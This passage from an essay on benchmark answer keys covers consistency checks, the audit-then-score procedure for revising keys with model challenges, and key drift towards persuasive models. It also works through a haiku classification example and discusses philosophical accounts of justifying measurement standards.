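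Running code shows what a program does on particular inputs. A test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in order will pass a program that always returns an empty list. To catch this error, the programmer writing the test has to know that sorting also means keeping every entry, and remember to check for that.

Later events can settle a forecast that no expert could have settled at the time. Someone still has to decide what counts, for instance whether a prime minister who resigns but stays on as caretaker has left office by June. A single event also provides little evidence about whether a probability was right, since a 70% forecast of rain is compatible with a dry day. Some outcomes are never observed. A court that refuses bail doesn't learn whether the defendant would have come back for trial, so a key made from recorded outcomes covers only the defendants whom judges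 released.

The remaining judgement is usually easier than the original one. For example, it takes less skill to see that a statement is about the wrong kind of number than to prove a theorem. None of the methods helps with the frost poem, because no proof or program can decide whether it is a haiku until somebody chooses a definition of haiku.

### What contradictory answers prove

When no one can establish the right answer, an evaluator can still look for answers that can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr propose this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for models that may become better than any human judge. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of boards equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would go up and down over the years. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony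 to his criminal record.

Each contradiction proves that the model made a mistake somewhere, as when models rejected their own examples of a slant rhyme. Sometimes it also gives a minimum size for the mistake. If a model puts the chance that a bill will pass at 70% and the chance that it won't at 50%, the two figures add up to 120%, so at least one of them is off by 10 points or more, whatever the right forecast was.

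Consistent answers don't show that a model is right. A chess engine that rated every position as equal would always give equivalent positions the same evaluation. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would be consistent about an event and its opposite, but not about three candidates for one job, whose chances would add up to 150%. If a model has learned to avoid contradictions, its errors may only have become harder to detect.

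The checks also need a rule for which answers conflict, and some rules are safer than others. The chess rule follows from the rules of the game. The rule that the 100 metres record can only get faster holds unless officials annul a record. The rule that an extra felony shouldn't help a defendant is a legal judgement, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

For the haiku, a useful rule is one that both sides accept. Changing "grey" to "gray" in the poem about the heron doesn't affect whether it is a haiku by the teacher's syllable count or by the Haiku Society's definition. If a model's verdict changes, the model has made a mistake by both standards, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose between them. She can check the key the same way. She can't use this check to find a mistake that the model or the key makes every time.

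### Auditing the key before scoring

Huang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts check each claim and record a verdict with their reasons. This is the first version of the key.
2. A model checks the same claims and gives its own verdicts and reasons.
3. Wherever the model disagrees with the key, it must submit evidence for its verdict.
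4. An adjudicator, whom the team calls an auditor, compares that evidence with the reasons on record and accepts the challenge if the model has the stronger case.
5. The accepted challenges go into a new version of the key.
6. The evaluators score the model's original answers against the new version.

The claims can be hard to check. One report stated that positive emotions such as hope were linked to greater engagement among language learners. An expert looked up the study and found that its figure covered all the learners' emotions combined, so it didn't support a claim about the positive ones.

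The team ran the procedure three times after the experts' first attempt, with a stronger challenger each time. SmolAgents is a publicly available research agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the team's own checking system.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on planted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
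| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | About 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The experts' accuracy rose by 30 percentage points, and the extra work took about half as long as the first round. The paper also breaks down how individual verdicts changed, in percentages that match the first round. On 40 of the planted claims, the expert was wrong and the model was right, and the expert switched to the right verdict on 32 of them (80%). On another 23, the expert was right and the model was wrong, and the expert switched to the wrong verdict on 4 (17%), so the experts weren't simply deferring to the model. Both were wrong on 16 claims, and none of those verdicts improved. A procedure that starts from disagreements can't reach such claims without a better challenger.

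No group of experts took a second look without seeing a model's evidence, so the second look itself may explain some of the improvement. The final 90.9% is also only 7 points above the score for rejecting everything, so an expert who had merely become more suspicious would have improved on this set too.

The rounds may also have given the team's own system an advantage. DeepFact-Eval challenged the key twice and then scored 83.4% against it with GPT-4.1. The best rival, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1% without having challenged the key, because the team only allows challenges from a system that beats the current leader on the planted claims. If the experts accepted some of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes, those answers now count as correct, and GPT-Researcher is marked wrong where it disagrees with them. This probably explains only a small part of the 14-point gap, but rescoring after GPT-Researcher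 had submitted its own challenges would show how much.

### Keys that drift towards persuasive models

Adjudicators who are open to good arguments will sometimes accept bad ones. Suppose a key has 50 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no items. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently of the key, would challenge 45 of those errors and 95 of the correct answers. In the first DeepFact round, adjudicators accepted 80% of right challenges and 17% of wrong ones. At those rates, they would correct 36 errors and introduce about 16, leaving about 30 errors in the key.

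If another model of the same quality challenges each new version of the key, improvement slows because there are fewer errors left to correct and slightly more correct answers to change wrongly. The number of errors levels off at about 23. If later models are no more accurate but write so well that adjudicators accept half of their wrong challenges, the number levels off at about 65, which is more than the original key had.

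The acceptance rates come from a few dozen planted claims, so the exact figures are imprecise. But they show that a key can get worse even when every change has a stated reason and an expert's approval. Anyone who revises a key this way should measure how often adjudicators accept wrong challenges, and planted items are a good way to do it.

**Blind adjudication** removes one source of bias by hiding which answer is the key's and which is the model's. In the DeepFact rounds, the experts didn't know how good each model was, but they did know which verdict was their own. Huang and colleagues used a blind comparison when they tested their system on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims. The system disagreed with 29 of SciFact's labels. In 12 of these cases, the evidence supplied with the label didn't support it. For the other 17, experts compared two anonymous explanations. They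 could decide between them in 10 cases, and preferred the system's in 4. On another collection, ExpertQA, experts saw neither verdict but could use search engines and language models to reach their own. They agreed with the system in 28 of 30 cases. The two collections differ in many ways, and ExpertQA's labels may be worse, but any expert who consulted a language model was also not a very independent judge of a dispute involving one.

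Hiding the names may not be enough if one explanation is three polished paragraphs and the other is a hurried note. A team could have someone rewrite both in the same short form, quoting the evidence and omitting everything else.

DeepFact replayed its rounds with a rule that an expert and a model both had to approve each change to the key, and the results were mixed. Accuracy on the planted claims rose from 86% to 88% in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The rule blocked some good corrections along with the bad ones.

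Huang and colleagues plan to leave most future auditing to models and bring experts back when more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. They also keep the planted claims hidden and watch for a fall in accuracy on them. These are sensible precautions, but counting changed verdicts misses claims where the key is wrong and every model agrees with it. Checking a random sample of undisputed items would help find these errors.

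### One revision worked through

Suppose a benchmark has models classify each of 1,000 poems as a haiku or not. Model A matches the key on 900 and model B on 880. Both models' answers can be used to challenge the key, and adjudicators review all 180 disputed poems without knowing where each answer came from.

| Who disagreed with the key | Poems | Challenges upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Only model A | 60 | 5 |
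| Only model B | 80 | 25 |
| Both models | 40 | 20 |
| Neither | 820 | None |

The new key differs from the old one on 50 poems. The evaluators keep a copy of the old key, publish the reasons for each change, and rescore both models from their stored answers. A gains 25 marks and loses 25 where it had matched a mistake in the old key, so its score stays at 900. B gains 45 and loses 5, so its score rises to 920, ahead of A.

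If the adjudicators had heard only A's challenges, they would have changed 25 answers, and A would have led by 925 to 895. Letting either all models or none challenge the key is therefore as important as judging the challenges well. Reporting the key's version with each score also matters, because A's 925 on one version isn't comparable to B's 920 on another.

Some of the answers for the 820 undisputed poems could still be wrong. The evaluators draw 60 of these poems at random and mix them in with the disputed ones, so that reviewers can't tell which answers are under challenge. If the reviewers find no mistakes in the 60, the evaluators can be 95% confident, as with the 60 controls in the medical study, that no more than about 5% of the undisputed answers are wrong, or about 40 poems. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewers would have to check roughly 250 undisputed poems and find no mistakes.

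The 5% limit holds only if the reviewers notice every error in the answers they check. If they had caught only 14 of 20 planted mistakes, the limit would rise to about 7%. If they all learned the 5-7-5 rule at the same school as the key-writer, the check would set no limit on errors caused by the rule.

The random check helps measure how good the models are, but it doesn't affect their ranking. A and B gave the same answer on each undisputed poem, so they are right or wrong together. Their scores differ only because of the 140 poems where just one of them challenged the key. Ten mistaken verdicts on those poems, all against A, would account for B's lead of 20. An evaluator who cares mainly about the ranking should spend any spare money on second opinions about those 140 poems.

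### Two defences of the circle, and an objection

In a revision like this, people's judgements about poems correct the key, and the key then affects how people judge poems. Philosophers have given two main accounts of why such a circle need not be vicious.

Nelson Goodman gave one of them in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he discusses how to justify the rules of logic. He argued that we give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. Both are justified when they fit together. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. An editor could revise both her definition of haiku and her classifications this way. She might drop the 5-7-5 rule because it excludes the frost poem, adopt a definition that mentions nature or the season,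 and then use it to reclassify a poem about her office that she had always called a haiku.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the other account, also in 1955, in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests". They were concerned with traits such as anxiety, which had no agreed measurement. They proposed that a theory should link the trait to other things through a network of predictions, and that a test becomes more trustworthy as those predictions come true. For a haiku key, one prediction might be that haiku journals accept poems marked 1 more often than 5-7-5 poems marked 0. Another might be that experienced readers who sort poems into piles, without being told what categories to use, tend to put the poems marked 1 together.

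A failed prediction doesn't show which part of the network is wrong. The key may be bad, or the editors may have been short of space that month. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and NYU's slides use it to explain why Regnault's test was better than De Luc's, since it relied on fewer assumptions that could have been wrong. The evaluators may also keep the key and claim less for it. Freiesleben and Zezulka make this the last step of their procedure for validating a score. Researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports before checking it again.

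Where it is available, the network of predictions is a better defence than reflective equilibrium, because the key-writer doesn't control whether her predictions come true, while reflective equilibrium can take place entirely in one person's head. For the haiku, the difference is smaller than it looks, since the journal editors and experienced readers also use the concept. For a test of whether a model understands electrical circuits, the key-writer can build the circuit and check her predictions against it.

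The old objection to both accounts is that a set of judgements can be consistent and still be wrong. The schoolteacher's rule for haiku agrees with his textbook and his pupils' poems, and it agrees with his answer key because he made the key from all three. He has reached equilibrium, and he correctly predicts what his colleagues will call a haiku.

Agreement of this kind was useful evidence in thermometry. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, which gave much lower temperatures. According to NYU, Chang concludes that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. The critics turned out to be right. Their methods included timing how long a hot object took to cool and measuring how far air expanded, and there is no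 obvious reason for errors in these to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* recounts Ian Hacking's version of the same argument, that seeing one pattern of dots through two completely different physical systems would be a preposterous coincidence if the pattern weren't real. The teacher's textbook, colleagues and pupils, however, agree because they all use the same rule, and they would still agree if the rule were wrong.

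That only partly answers the objection, because several sources could share an unknown mistake. Chang seems to accept this. According to NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature*, he takes coherence as a basis for progress rather than for justification. On his view, evaluators could have good reason to prefer the second version of a key to the first without being able to show that the second is correct. The teacher could make that kind of progress too, if he read enough classical Japanese haiku to find some that break his rule. He would then have to decide whether to give up the rule or stop counting those poems as haiku.
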